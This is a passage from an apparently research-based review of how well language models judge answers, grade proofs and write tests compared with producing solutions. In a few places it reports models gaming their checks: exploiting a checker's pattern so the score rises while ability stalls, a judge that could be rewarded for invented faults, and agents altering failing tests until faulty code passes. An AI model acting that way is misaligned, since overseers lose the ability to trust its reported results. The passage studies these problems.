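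The tolerance has limits. Another model collapsed when 30% of questions had reversed scores. Training budgets are also finite, so a model that learns more slowly can end up less accurate. In Rad and colleagues' experiments, accuracy reached 14.6% to 16.0% with a check that had a *J* of 0.3, depending on the mix of errors, compared with 20.8% with clean scores.

The coupling is tighter when a check's errors follow a pattern that the model can exploit, as with the word "python". In one logic experiment, the model's true performance stalled after about 250 training steps while its score kept rising. Judges can also be too inaccurate to train on. In another study, training with judges that were at most 81% accurate left the model worse than before, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. Bad checks hold back real ability in these cases, but a team that watches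 only the score will see steady progress. To discover the problem, it needs a second check that the model has not trained against.

This evidence comes mostly from small models and mathematical tasks. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and few used one with more than 32 billion parameters. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of checks on long agent tasks, though developers now use models heavily for such tasks.

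Even if generation and checking were tightly linked in training, that would not guarantee good checks in use. Developers can train a model on problems with known answers and then give it problems whose answers nobody knows. For example, a model could learn tax law from thousands of decided cases and then have to apply a rule that parliament passed last week. Its training would probably help it read the new rule well, but the tax office would not yet have decided any cases to check its answers against.

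## Whether models judge answers as well as they produce them

A team without an answer key can still ask a model whether an answer is right. Optimists argue that a model that gets better at solving problems also gets better at recognising wrong solutions, while pessimists argue that it also gets better at writing wrong solutions that look right. Mathematics is the most convenient subject for testing this, because researchers can hide the right answers from the judging model and then use them to grade its judgments.

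### Measuring the gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, define the generation-verification gap as the accuracy gained by keeping only the answers that a judge accepts:

**gap = accuracy of accepted answers − accuracy of all answers**

The judge can be the model that wrote the answers or a different one. A gap of zero means its verdicts don't help, and a negative gap means they do harm.

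Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. When it judges its own answers, it accepts 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones, or 54 right answers and 12 wrong ones. Its accepted answers are 81.8% accurate (54 out of 66), which is 21.8 percentage points above its accuracy on all 100 questions. A newer model gets 90 right and accepts 95% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. Its accepted answers are 94.5% accurate, only 4.5 points above its overall accuracy.

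The gap shrank partly because there was little room left. Even a perfect judge could have added only 10 points to the newer model's accuracy. Song and colleagues therefore also calculate a relative gap, which they work out for each question and then average:

**relative gap = gap ÷ (100% − accuracy of all answers)**

If all the questions are equally hard, the relative gap is 54.5% for the older model and 44.8% for the newer one. By this measure the newer model judges its own work somewhat worse, which fits the drop in catch rate from 70% to 50%.

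But the relative gap has its own bias. The next table holds the older model's acceptance rates fixed, at 90% for right answers and 30% for wrong ones, and changes only the accuracy of the answers.

| Accuracy of all answers | Accuracy of accepted answers | Gap (points) | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25.0% | 15.0 | 16.7% |
| 60% | 81.8% | 21.8 | 54.5% |
| 90% | 96.4% | 6.4 | 64.3% |

The relative gap almost quadruples even though the judge never improves. When most answers are wrong, even a fairly good judge accepts mostly wrong ones. So a relative gap that rises from one model to the next is weak evidence that judging has improved.

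### Larger judges and larger generators

Song and colleagues measured the gap in models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, using school arithmetic problems and harder competition problems. Each model wrote 128 answers to every question and gave one verdict on each answer. When the models reasoned first and then gave a score out of ten, the relative gap rose steadily with the computing power used to train them. The raw gap did not show this trend, and neither did the relative gap under some other ways of asking for verdicts. The smallest models had a gap of zero or less under nearly every method, even though they answered some questions correctly.

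Better answers alone could explain part of that rise. A second experiment avoids this problem by changing the judge and keeping the generator the same. The table gives the gap in percentage points for four Qwen-2 models on the arithmetic problems. Model sizes are in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

| Model that answers | 0.5B judge | 1.5B judge | 7B judge | 72B judge |
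|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.6 | 2.4 | 5.1 | 21.6 |
| 1.5B | 0.1 | 2.8 | 3.8 | 15.1 |
| 7B | −1.4 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 5.3 |
| 72B | −3.1 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 2.3 |

Larger judges add more accuracy in every row, which supports the optimists. The gap also tends to shrink down each column as the generator grows. This is partly because larger generators leave less room for improvement, but that cannot explain why the smallest judge made the largest model's answers worse. When each model judges its own answers, the gap is 0.6, 2.8, 2.0 and 2.3 points from smallest to largest, so above the smallest size, the effects of a larger judge and a larger generator roughly cancel out.

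The results also depend on the task. Although a Sudoku is easy to check, only the largest models gained anything from checking their own 4×4 grids. Filtering raised the 72B Qwen-2 model's accuracy from about 9% to 26%. A quick checking procedure evidently helps only if the model can carry it out reliably. On trivia questions, filtering added less than one percentage point for models of any size. Song and colleagues suggest that a model either learned the fact in training or didn't, so rechecking its answer helps little.

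They also trained models on their own accepted answers over several rounds. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, about as quickly in large models as in small ones. That fits the pessimists' claim that a model cannot keep improving by training on answers it has accepted itself.

Zhou and colleagues, whose judges missed more of the strong generators' mistakes, also varied the difficulty of the problems. They counted a problem as easy if most attempts by their 15 models succeeded. As problems became easier, judges accepted more of the correct answers but did not consistently catch more or fewer of the wrong ones. A team that sees its judge accept correct answers to easy problems therefore learns little about how many wrong answers it would catch.

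The judge's own problem-solving ability mattered most at medium difficulty, where judging performance rose almost linearly with it (correlation above 0.9). It helped little on hard mathematics problems. On hard logic and science questions written in ordinary language, the judges did worse than chance.

Filtering can still make a weak generator much more useful. On one set of fairly easy mathematics problems, the 9B version of Google's Gemma 2 was 10.3 points less accurate than the 27B version. After GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the gap shrank to 2.5 points. The strongest generators gained the least from filtering.

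### Recognising a fact and recalling it

*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of generation-verification gap. A *computational* gap arises when working out an answer takes more steps than checking it, as with Sudoku. A *factual* gap is the difference between recalling a fact, such as a name, and recognising it. An *aesthetic* gap is the difference between writing a fine sonnet and recognising one. The paper studies the factual gap because nobody can score the aesthetic kind objectively and the computational kind is hard to trace to particular training data.

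Researchers invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari, so that they could control exactly what the models had seen. They trained eight open models on ten differently worded sentences about each fact. The models learned to recognise the right answer before they could produce it. With more training, most of them learned to do both and the gap closed. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, the models' ability to state the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to recognise them declined more slowly.

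Davidson and colleagues found a similar pattern in commercial models, which they asked about share prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. GPT 5.4 was right 50% of the time when asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013. When it was shown a score and had to judge it, it accepted 80% of the correct scores and rejected 88% of the wrong ones, for an average accuracy of 84%.

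The difference between 84% and 50% exaggerates the advantage of recognition over recall, because guesses are right half the time on yes-or-no questions and almost never on open ones. A model that recalled half of the scores and guessed the rest would average 75% on the yes-or-no questions. By that estimate, recognition added about 9 points to what recall and guessing would have achieved.

This seems to conflict with the trivia result, where models gained almost nothing from judging their own answers. The results probably differ because the wrong answers came from different sources. Davidson and colleagues supplied the wrong scores themselves, whereas a model that filters its own answers has to reject the ones it already found most plausible. A model can therefore be useful for checking somebody else's claim even if it gains little from checking its own.

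The researchers also changed a fact by replacing the answer in every training sentence and training the models again. The models then gave the new answer, but still accepted the old one as correct when shown it. The new sentences never stated that the old answer was now false, and real news often doesn't either. If the landlords' deduction limit rose from €1,000 to €1,500, a model might write software with the new limit and still approve a program that used the old one.

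Commercial models showed slight signs of the same problem with the Billboard music chart, which changes every week. They were less likely to reject a song that had held the given rank a week earlier or later than to reject a random song from the top ten. Raising the models' reasoning effort did not close the gap between recall and recognition on the other three sets of facts. A team also can't assume that a second company's model will catch the errors the first one misses. On share prices, GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash were each more than 90% accurate, but they failed on the same questions over twice as often as expected by chance.

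### Judging long proofs

For longer work, there is some evidence of the reverse, that models produce answers better than they judge them. West, Lu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *The Generative AI Paradox* that models can produce impressive text and images without understanding them equally well. Their experiments supported this overall, although results varied between tasks.

Mathematical proofs in ordinary language are a demanding test of a model's ability to judge answers. Many have no final answer to compare with a key, and unlike machine-checked proofs, they contain steps that a reader has to interpret. In mid-2025, models seemed nearly as good as people at judging them. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro judged proofs with 88.1% accuracy, compared with 90.4% for human judges.

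Models did worse as judges in a later test on university mathematics, *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026). Forty-eight experts spent more than 1,000 hours grading five models' proofs for 272 problems, and seven models then graded the same proofs. The strongest judge, GPT-5.2 Pro, passed 38% of the proofs that the experts had failed, and Llama 4 Maverick passed 75%. Judges barely favoured proofs from their own model family, so favouritism does not explain the leniency. The proofs differed from those in the 2025 test, so the two results do not show that judging got worse.

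Comparing successive model releases requires testing them on the same problems and proofs. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on writing proofs for 245 problems and on judging 888 model-written proofs that experts had already marked. The models included two OpenAI releases, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5.

| | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Undergraduate problems proved | 53.0% | 64.5% |
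| Doctoral-exam problems proved | 26.7% | 48.9% |
| Valid proofs accepted | 66.9% | 78.9% |
| Flawed proofs rejected | 65.0% | 73.3% |
| Flawed proofs rejected for the right reasons | 50.8% | 55.1% |

The share of undergraduate problems that the model failed to prove fell by 24%, from 47.0% to 35.5%. The share of flawed proofs it accepted also fell by 24%, from 35.0% to 26.7%, and false alarms fell by more than a third. By these measures, the model's judging improved at least as fast as its proving.

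The last row is less encouraging. It counts a rejection only if the model's explanation agreed with the experts' analysis of what was wrong. By that standard, misses fell by just 9%, from 49.2% to 44.9%. The explanation matters to anyone who has to repair a bad proof, though it may not matter to someone who only has to discard it.

Two releases from one company are weak evidence of a trend, and OpenAI has since released stronger models. The comparison also used a fixed collection of proofs from various models, so it does not measure how well GPT-5.5 catches mistakes in its own proofs. Zhou and colleagues' results suggest those mistakes would be harder to catch.

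Among models from different companies, proving and judging were only loosely related. Claude Opus 4.8 proved 59.0% of the undergraduate problems and the open model gpt-oss-120b proved 20.5%, but they rejected almost the same share of flawed proofs, 37.9% and 38.7%. Kong and colleagues also compared all 11 models on 31 doctoral-level problems that appeared in both tests, and found a rank correlation of only 0.21 between proving and overall judging. Proving correlated much more strongly with rejecting flawed proofs (0.78) and negatively with accepting valid ones (−0.49). These correlations are rough because they cover only 11 models, but they suggest that better provers tend to be stricter judges.

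A strict judge can still be inaccurate. GPT-5.5 wrongly rejected 95 valid proofs, and in 94 of those cases it mistook something harmless, such as a conventional omission or a choice of notation, for a serious error. It also overlooked kinds of errors that it rarely made itself. Only 2 of its own 94 failed proofs had failed because of a structural error, such as an incomplete argument, but as a judge it missed errors of that kind in 25 proofs.

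### How much the question and the reference matter

Models may already have some of the checking ability they seem to lack. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and four smaller open models on proofs for olympiad problems. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected. The smaller models came within about 10 points of the leading ones, although they changed their verdicts more often when asked again. The wording of the prompt made a bigger difference than the choice of model. One prompt that demanded strict step-by-step checking lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27 points, mainly because the model rejected correct proofs.

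The researchers then had an AI agent search for better prompts. Between them, 12 prompts enabled gpt-oss-120b to find 137 of 140 known errors. One of the most effective told the model to repair the proof and then reject it if the repair was substantial. This made use of the models' tendency to silently fill gaps in the proofs they were checking. Some of these prompts also made the model reject more than a third of correct proofs, so the agent assembled a more balanced set, with a proof accepted if at least 8 of 12 readings approved it. On one collection of proofs, this raised the balanced accuracy of Qwen3.5-35B from 75.5% to 85.2%, above that of the two leading models.

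The smaller model improved without retraining, which supports the optimists' view. But the search needed proofs with known errors. Human experts had graded the proofs, and another model had located the errors using correct solutions and marking schemes.

Seeing a correct solution also helps the judge. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted subtle errors in correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, producing 48 solutions to grade from 0 to 7. They measured agreement with a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and that penalises large differences most. Two human experts reached 0.76. Models that saw only the problem and the solution being graded reached at most 0.53 against the experts' grades. Given a correct solution and a marking scheme as well, the models did better on average but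 stayed below 0.70.

A judge may not need to be especially capable if it is given a correct solution. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) reports that cheap models given one matched leading models at deciding whether a proof should pass or fail. Having the solution probably spares the judge some of the work, which is close to what the pessimists claim. The method can't be used on open problems, because nobody has a correct solution to give the judge.

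### Training a model to judge

If judging does not reliably improve along with answering, developers can train it directly. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of each of three small Qwen2.5 models on mathematics problems. They rewarded one version for correct answers and the other only for correctly judging its own answers. The table shows how accurately each version judged a different model's solutions.

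| Model | Before training | After training to answer | After training to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Training the models to answer left the smallest model's judgement almost unchanged and made the middle-sized model's judgement worse. Only the largest model's judgement improved, by nearly as much as when it was trained to judge. The advantage of training models separately to judge might therefore disappear in bigger models, but results from three small models are not enough to tell.

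Training the models to judge answers also improved the answers they produced, about as much as the usual training did. Averaged over six sets of problems, the 7B model scored 38.4% after training to judge and 38.9% after training to answer, and the judging version needed only about a quarter as much text to solve a problem. Work on checking can evidently improve generation too. That makes such work more attractive to developers, but it may not narrow the gap between checking and generation.

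The Chinese company DeepSeek went further and trained a judge and a prover together. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, started from the observation that models trained only to reach correct final answers often declared flawed proofs valid. Their method had five steps:

1. Mathematicians scored a sample of model-written proofs. A rigorous proof earned 1, a sound one with minor errors 0.5, and a fatally flawed one 0.
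2. The researchers trained a judge to describe a proof's faults and predict its score. Its reward was 1 minus the difference between its score and the mathematicians' score.
3. A judge could earn the full reward by giving a bad proof the right score while inventing faults that weren't there. The researchers therefore trained a second model, again on mathematicians' marks, to check whether the reported faults were real, and added its verdict to the judge's reward.
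4. They trained the prover with the judge's score as its main reward. The prover also had to assess its own proof, and 24% of the weight in its reward went to the quality of that assessment.
5. As the prover improved, its faults became harder to find in a single reading. The researchers had the judge read each new proof many times and the second model confirm any faults. They then used the resulting scores to train the judge further.

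In the last two rounds of training, these automatic scores replaced human marking completely. The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. Mathematicians confirmed the results. For the hardest problems, the system kept revising its proofs until a proof passed 64 separate checks or the system ran out of attempts.

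This is the best evidence that a judge can improve alongside a prover even when no computer can check each step. Repeated reading produced training material that a single reading would have missed, and confirming a reported fault was easier than finding one. The process still began with human marks, which were used to train both the judge and the model that checked it. Shao and colleagues say that the automatic scores agreed well with expert judgement, but they don't report what share of the final prover's mistakes the final judge caught. Their main figure for the quality of the judge's reports, a rise from 0.85 to 0.96, came from the model that checked the judge.

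Kong and colleagues report catch rates for a judge they trained in a similar way. They took an open 35B model that could prove only 27% of their undergraduate problems and trained it on about 2,000 proofs marked by experts and about 1,200 flawed proofs that models had repaired using the experts' suggestions. In testing, the judge read each proof eight times, and a proof was accepted only if the judge approved it every time. On 94 proofs kept out of its training, it rejected 85.0% of the flawed ones and accepted 79.4% of the valid ones. GPT-5.5, a far better prover, read the same proofs once each, rejecting 80.0% of the flawed ones and accepting 63.2% of the valid ones. Most of the small judge's advantage was therefore in accepting valid proofs. It had also trained on other proofs from the same benchmark, so it might do less well on unfamiliar mathematics.

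## Tests written by models: fault detection and shared mistakes

A test runs the program, so its result doesn't depend on how convincing the code looks, whereas confident writing can mislead a judge that reads a proof. But the result is only as good as the test's inputs and expected outputs. Models now choose both for a great deal of software, often for code they have just written.

### Scores for writing tests

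SWT-Bench, which the company LogicStar developed with ETH Zurich, has scores going back to GPT-4. In each task, the model receives a real bug report and the unrepaired code, and writes tests. It succeeds if at least one test fails on that code and all of them pass once the developers' own repair is in place. In SWE-bench, an older benchmark that uses the same projects and reports, the model writes the repair instead.

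GPT-4 succeeded on 3.6% of the reports in SWT-Bench's Lite set when researchers simply asked it for a test. It reached up to 18.5% inside an agent that could search and run the code. A system using Claude 3.7 Sonnet later reached 52.5%, and *ReProAgent* (2026) reports 58.4% on Lite and 70.3% on SWT-Bench's Verified set. Bug-fixing scores rose from a similarly low start. Claude 2 repaired 1.96% of the issues in the original SWE-bench, while LLM Stats' *SWE-Bench Verified* leaderboard lists Claude Fable 5 at 95.0%.

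These figures suggest that both skills have improved greatly, but they don't show which improved faster. The agent, meaning the software around a model, can affect scores as much as the model does. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 12.3% on SWT-Bench in one agent and 28.3% in another. *Multi-SWT-Bench* (Kusama, Nakashima and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger difference for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which succeeded on 11.8% of tasks in one agent and 55.3% in another.

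A fairer comparison measures how well one model writes tests and repairs code for the same bugs. In *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* (2026), an agent running GPT-5-mini wrote a successful test for 60.5% of bug reports when its only task was testing, and a correct repair for 58.7% when its only task was repair. By this measure, the model was about equally good at both.

Successive model releases show mixed progress in writing tests. Microsoft's *Test Generation* leaderboard uses bugs in AL, the programming language of the company's business software. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a successful test in 45.5% of attempts, and Opus 4.6, released ten weeks later, did so in 60.4%. The two models' bug-fixing scores were almost identical, at 80.9% and 80.8%, on There's AI For That's *SWE-bench Verified* page. Testing therefore seems to have improved while bug fixing did not, contrary to what pessimists expect. However,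 Opus 4.6 took nearly three times as long per task, and SWE-bench Verified left less room for improvement. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Codex and GPT-5.3 Codex scored 44.0% and 45.3% on Microsoft's tasks, a difference well within the margin of error.

Models that are better at repairing code are not always better at writing tests. Michelini and Neubig report in *The OpenHands Index* that many models are close on repairing Python projects, but Claude is far ahead on writing tests.

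Python scores also overstate how well the models test code in other languages. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 82.5% of Kusama and colleagues' Python tasks but only 52.5% of their C++ tasks. Across all eight languages, Opus 5 succeeded on 65.3% of tasks and GPT-6 Astra on 56.5%. Opus 5 wrote at least one test that distinguished the broken code from the repaired code in 79.4% of tasks, so in about 14% it found the bug but also wrote another test that failed on the correct repair.

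Better models have made some specialised testing tools unnecessary. In *How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?*, Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2026) took four tools built around older models such as GPT-3.5 and reran them with newer ones. One tool lists the paths that execution can take through a method and prompts the model for a test of each. Another gives the model the lines that no test has reached. For comparison, the researchers gave the model a plain prompt asking for tests and sent back any error messages, up to five times.

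Tests from the plain prompt detected 33.8% of the small faults that the researchers had planted in 393 Java classes. This percentage is called the *mutation score*. The best of the four tools detected 28.4%, but made about half as many requests to the model. The study appeared in January 2026 and used GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3, which were already old or small by then, so current models would probably score higher. About 20% of the generated tests did not compile and about 43% did not pass.

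The researchers assumed that the existing code was correct, so they discarded the tests that failed. The remaining tests could warn a team when a later change broke something, but they could not reveal existing faults. Teams need tests of newly generated code to reveal those faults.

### Catching wrong repairs and accepting correct ones

A test that fails before one repair and passes after it may still be a poor check of other repairs. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *SWEPatchTest*, using 82,579 patches (proposed code changes) that coding agents had written for 619 tasks. Each task had on average about 45 correct patches and 89 wrong ones, according to the benchmark's official tests. The models wrote tests from each task's issue description, and the researchers ran these on every patch.

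| | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6-sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patches rejected | 74.1% | 85.9% | 83.7% | 88.6% |
| Correct patches accepted | 76.5% | 66.8% | 62.2% | 50.2% |
| Tasks with every verdict right | 5.5% | 7.1% | 7.9% | 9.2% |

Tests written by Claude Opus 5 caught many more wrong patches than those written by the earlier Opus 4.8, but they also accepted fewer correct ones. If every correct patch the tests did not accept counts as a false alarm, *J*, the catch rate minus the false alarm rate, rose only from 51 to 53 points. Most of the improvement in the catch rate therefore came from stricter tests, which were only slightly better at telling correct patches from wrong ones.

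GPT-5.6-sol had the highest catch rate in the study but accepted only half of the correct patches. On DeepSWE, the part of the benchmark with long engineering tasks, it rejected 96.8% of wrong patches and accepted 34.3% of correct ones. A team that used these tests as a filter would discard about two thirds of its correct patches. The standard in the last row of the table is severe, since one mistake among more than a hundred patches fails the whole task. Lu and colleagues also removed tasks that were easy for most models.

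One of their examples shows both kinds of error in a single set of tests. In the web server Caddy, a setting that should have accepted several network addresses failed on the second one. GPT-5.6-sol's test failed on the broken code and passed on the official repair. It did not check the order of the addresses, which the official tests checked, so it accepted a patch that those tests rejected. It also required an error message when the setting was empty, so it rejected a patch that the official tests accepted. The bug report mentioned neither the order nor the empty setting.

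*Beyond Fail-to-Pass* examined what happens when a model uses such a test to guide a repair. In one example, the mathematics library SymPy left out brackets when printing certain fractions, which changed their value. A weak test checked only that the output differed from the known wrong output, so it accepted a repair that altered the expression before printing and left the underlying fault in place. A stricter test compared the output with the exact correct expression and rejected that repair.

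The researchers separated strict tests from weak ones by having a model produce plausible but wrong variations on each correct repair, then comparing the generated test's results with those of the project's own test. Giving an agent a strict test raised its rate of correct repairs from 67.3% to 75.8%. Weak tests left the rate unchanged at 69.5%. Tests that rejected the correct repair lowered the rate from 44.5% to 40.9%. A false alarm can thus create a fault if an agent changes its code to satisfy the test.

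### Tests that copy the code's mistakes

Many teams ask a model for a program and then, in the same conversation, for tests of it. In July 2026 Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured what this order costs. These are the experiments behind the loss of fault detection mentioned earlier, and they had four steps:

1. Five models each wrote ten solutions to every task in three collections of Python exercises.
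2. The researchers ran the solutions against each collection's own tests and kept programs that gave wrong outputs. They dropped programs that crashed and those that failed more than half the tests. From what remained, they chose one program per task for each model, the one that failed the fewest tests.
3. The model then wrote tests under different conditions. In some it saw only the task description, in others also the faulty program, or only the program. In a further condition, the researchers put the faulty program into the conversation as the model's own earlier answer and then asked for tests.
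4. A fault counted as detected if a test failed on the faulty program and passed on the reference solution.

Tests written in the same conversation as the faulty program detected about 14% of the faults, compared with about 25% for tests written in a fresh conversation from the description alone. All five models showed this gap, which ranged from 7.9 to 17.7 percentage points.

Models made little use of the description once they had seen the code. Giving them the description as well as the code raised detection by only 1.9 points, and then removing the code raised it by another 13.2. Asking the model to summarise the code first, to reason step by step or to question its own tests did not restore the lost detections. With self-questioning, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests instead of 4,374 and still caught fewer faults than it did from the description alone.

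The most likely explanation for the extra detections is that tests written from the description more often expected the right answer. They did not find more faults by running more of the program, since the tests reached almost the same share of its lines in most conditions, and those written from the description often tried fewer inputs that made the faulty program misbehave. On one collection, the researchers made the descriptions deliberately vague, and tests written from these still found more faults than tests written with the code in view.

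The researchers selected hard faults, so the 14% and 25% catch rates don't apply to faults in general. The programs were also short exercises, and most of the models were small. The comparison between conditions is still sound because every condition used the same faulty programs. It also shows that hiding the code has limited benefit, since tests written without access to it still missed three quarters of the faults.

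In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (September 2026), Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues separated the choice of test inputs from the choice of expected answers. They collected 233,300 programs from the same five models, found faults in 73,785 and kept 6,066 that were hard to expose. They then drew test suites from a large pool of model-written tests according to three common standards of thoroughness: running every line, taking both sides of every decision, and detecting as many planted faults as possible.

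On average, the resulting test suites included an input that made the faulty program misbehave for 32% to 39% of the faults, but they detected only 1% to 2%. The gap was extreme for GPT-5-mini, whose tests triggered about 80% of the faults on the largest collection of tasks but detected about 1%. The tests used the right inputs but recorded the wrong output as correct.

Part of this result may come from how the tests were made. Hamidi and colleagues used the plain method from the January study with its default settings, which run each test and send any errors back to the model to fix. If a test rightly fails on a faulty program, the model may change the test until it passes despite the fault. Konstantinou and colleagues had turned off this feedback in July and let the model fix only tests that would not compile. Coding agents that keep editing until everything passes can make the same mistake.

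The study also casts doubt on the mutation score as a measure of progress. Suites chosen to detect planted faults triggered no more of the models' real faults than suites chosen to run every line. A newer model could therefore get a higher mutation score without catching many more of those real faults.

However, the tests models write don't always match the code they are given. Haroon, Khan and Gulzar (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution*, made small changes to programs from a public collection, such as stopping a loop one step early. They had eight models write tests for the changed programs without a description of what the programs were for. Of about 119,000 tests, about 24,000 failed on the changed programs, and 99% of these passed on the originals. The models had apparently matched the changed programs to a familiar kind of program and written tests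 for its usual behaviour.

Haroon and colleagues treated each change as a new requirement, so they counted these tests as errors. If the change had been an accident, the same tests would have caught it. GPT-5.2 did worse than GPT-5 Mini by the study's measure, with 56.2% of its tests passing on the changed programs against 82.9%. But a team looking for accidental faults might prefer GPT-5.2. The model's memory can serve as an oracle for familiar programs, but it doesn't help when a customer wants something unusual, and the code doesn't show which case applies.

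### The arithmetic of shared mistakes

Suppose a model misreads 10% of tasks when it writes code and 10% when it writes tests. If it misreads a task the same way both times, the tests pass despite the fault. The table compares 1,000 tasks in which the misreadings are independent with 1,000 in which the tests repeat 60% of the code's misreadings.

| | Independent misreadings | Tests repeat 60% |
|---|---|---|
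| Code and tests both right | 810 | 860 |
| Code wrong, tests right: fault caught | 90 | 40 |
| Code right, tests wrong: false alarm | 90 | 40 |
| Both wrong: fault escapes | 10 | 60 |

When misreadings are shared rather than independent, 6% of tasks fail silently instead of 1%, although neither the code nor the tests contain more mistakes. The 1% is a maximum, because two independent misreadings may differ and so cause a conflict between code and tests. The team would also see 80 such conflicts instead of 180, and could easily take the drop as a sign of better work.

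*Beyond Fail-to-Pass* measured the overlap in practice. When GPT-5-mini wrote a repair and a test together, the repair was wrong for 38.3% of bug reports and the test for 27.7%. Both were wrong for 19.9% of reports, compared with the 10.6% expected if the errors were independent. In 51.8% of the cases with a wrong repair, the test was wrong too, not far from the invented 60%. In the remaining cases with a wrong repair, the test failed on the buggy code and passed on the correct repair, but it also passed on the wrong one.

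Human programmers share mistakes as well. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested an idea from safety engineering, that several separately written programs could vote on each answer. Students at two American universities independently wrote 27 versions of a missile-defence program from one specification, and the researchers ran each version on a million inputs. Some inputs were harder for everybody, so at least two versions failed on the same input 1,255 times, about ten times as often as their individual failure rates would predict if failures were independent.

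For the trend, the important question is whether models' errors grow more alike as the models improve. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that they do. Accurate models agree often just because both are usually right, so the researchers corrected for this. In simplified form, their measure is:

**similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)**

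In the table above, independent code and tests are both right or both wrong on 82% of tasks. With shared misreadings, this rises to 92%. The similarity is therefore (0.92 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.56, where independence would give 0. The full measure also distinguishes between different wrong answers and uses the probability that each model gives to each answer. Across 130 models, more capable ones made more similar mistakes.

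*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) later reached the same conclusion with more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had more correlated errors, even when the models came from different companies.

This only partly supports the pessimists. Both studies used multiple-choice questions and models that are now old, so they don't measure how often tests written by one current model repeat another's faults. SWT-Bench also reports that issues that are hard to test are not especially likely to be hard to repair, which suggests that separate attempts are still partly independent.

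The share of tasks with escaped faults can fall even as a model's code and tests make more similar mistakes. Suppose a newer model misreads only 4% of tasks, but its tests repeat 90% of those misreadings because the tasks it still misreads have wording that misleads everybody. Then 3.6% of tasks fail silently, down from 6%, while the share of misreadings that the tests catch falls from 40% to 10%. If the team uses the new model to do 2,000 tasks instead of 1,000, escaped faults rise from 60 to 72, compared with the roughly three expected if mistakes in the code and tests were independent.

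### Tests written by people fail too

Almost all of these studies take human-written tests or solutions as ground truth, but human-written tests have faults too. The best-known example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug reports that OpenAI published in 2024 after people screened the tasks and tests for quality.

In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 of these tasks. OpenAI chose tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious problems in the tests or the task description for 59.4% of the audited tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details of one particular solution and so could reject other working solutions. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention.

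OpenAI had picked tasks that its model often failed, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. But even if the other 362 tasks were perfect, about 82 of the 500, or 16%, would be flawed. A model that scores 95% must therefore be passing many tests that can reject correct work. It could do so by remembering the original repairs, which are public, and OpenAI found that leading models could reproduce some of them from memory. OpenHands' *AI Coding Benchmarks Explained* also rates the benchmark's contamination risk as high. The rise in bug-fixing scores therefore probably overstates how much generation has improved, which suggests that generation and checking are improving at more similar rates than SWE-bench alone indicates.

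Human-written tests can also be too lenient. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used a model to write more tests for SWE-bench and found 345 wrong repairs that the original tests had passed. This is good evidence for the optimists. It also means that some of the "false alarms" in studies of model-written tests may be real faults. Lu and colleagues reduced this problem by having a model audit the official tests and then reviewing the results by hand.

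### How much the remedies help

The easiest remedy is to write the tests before the code, or at least in a fresh conversation that contains only the task description. In the July experiment, this reduced the share of missed faults from about 86% to 75%, a worthwhile improvement for almost no extra effort.

Hiding the code can make it harder to write working tests in larger projects, where a test has to fit the existing software. GPT-5-mini wrote successful tests for 72.3% of bug reports when it wrote the repair and the test together, compared with 60.5% when it wrote only the test. *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* therefore proposes a compromise. The agent first writes a test of the reported symptom and isn't allowed to change the program. It then works on the repair and the test together, and in each round it makes deliberately wrong variations of its current repair. If too many of them pass the test,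 the agent strengthens the test. Correct repairs rose from 61.7% to 69.4%, and the method doesn't require the right repair in advance.

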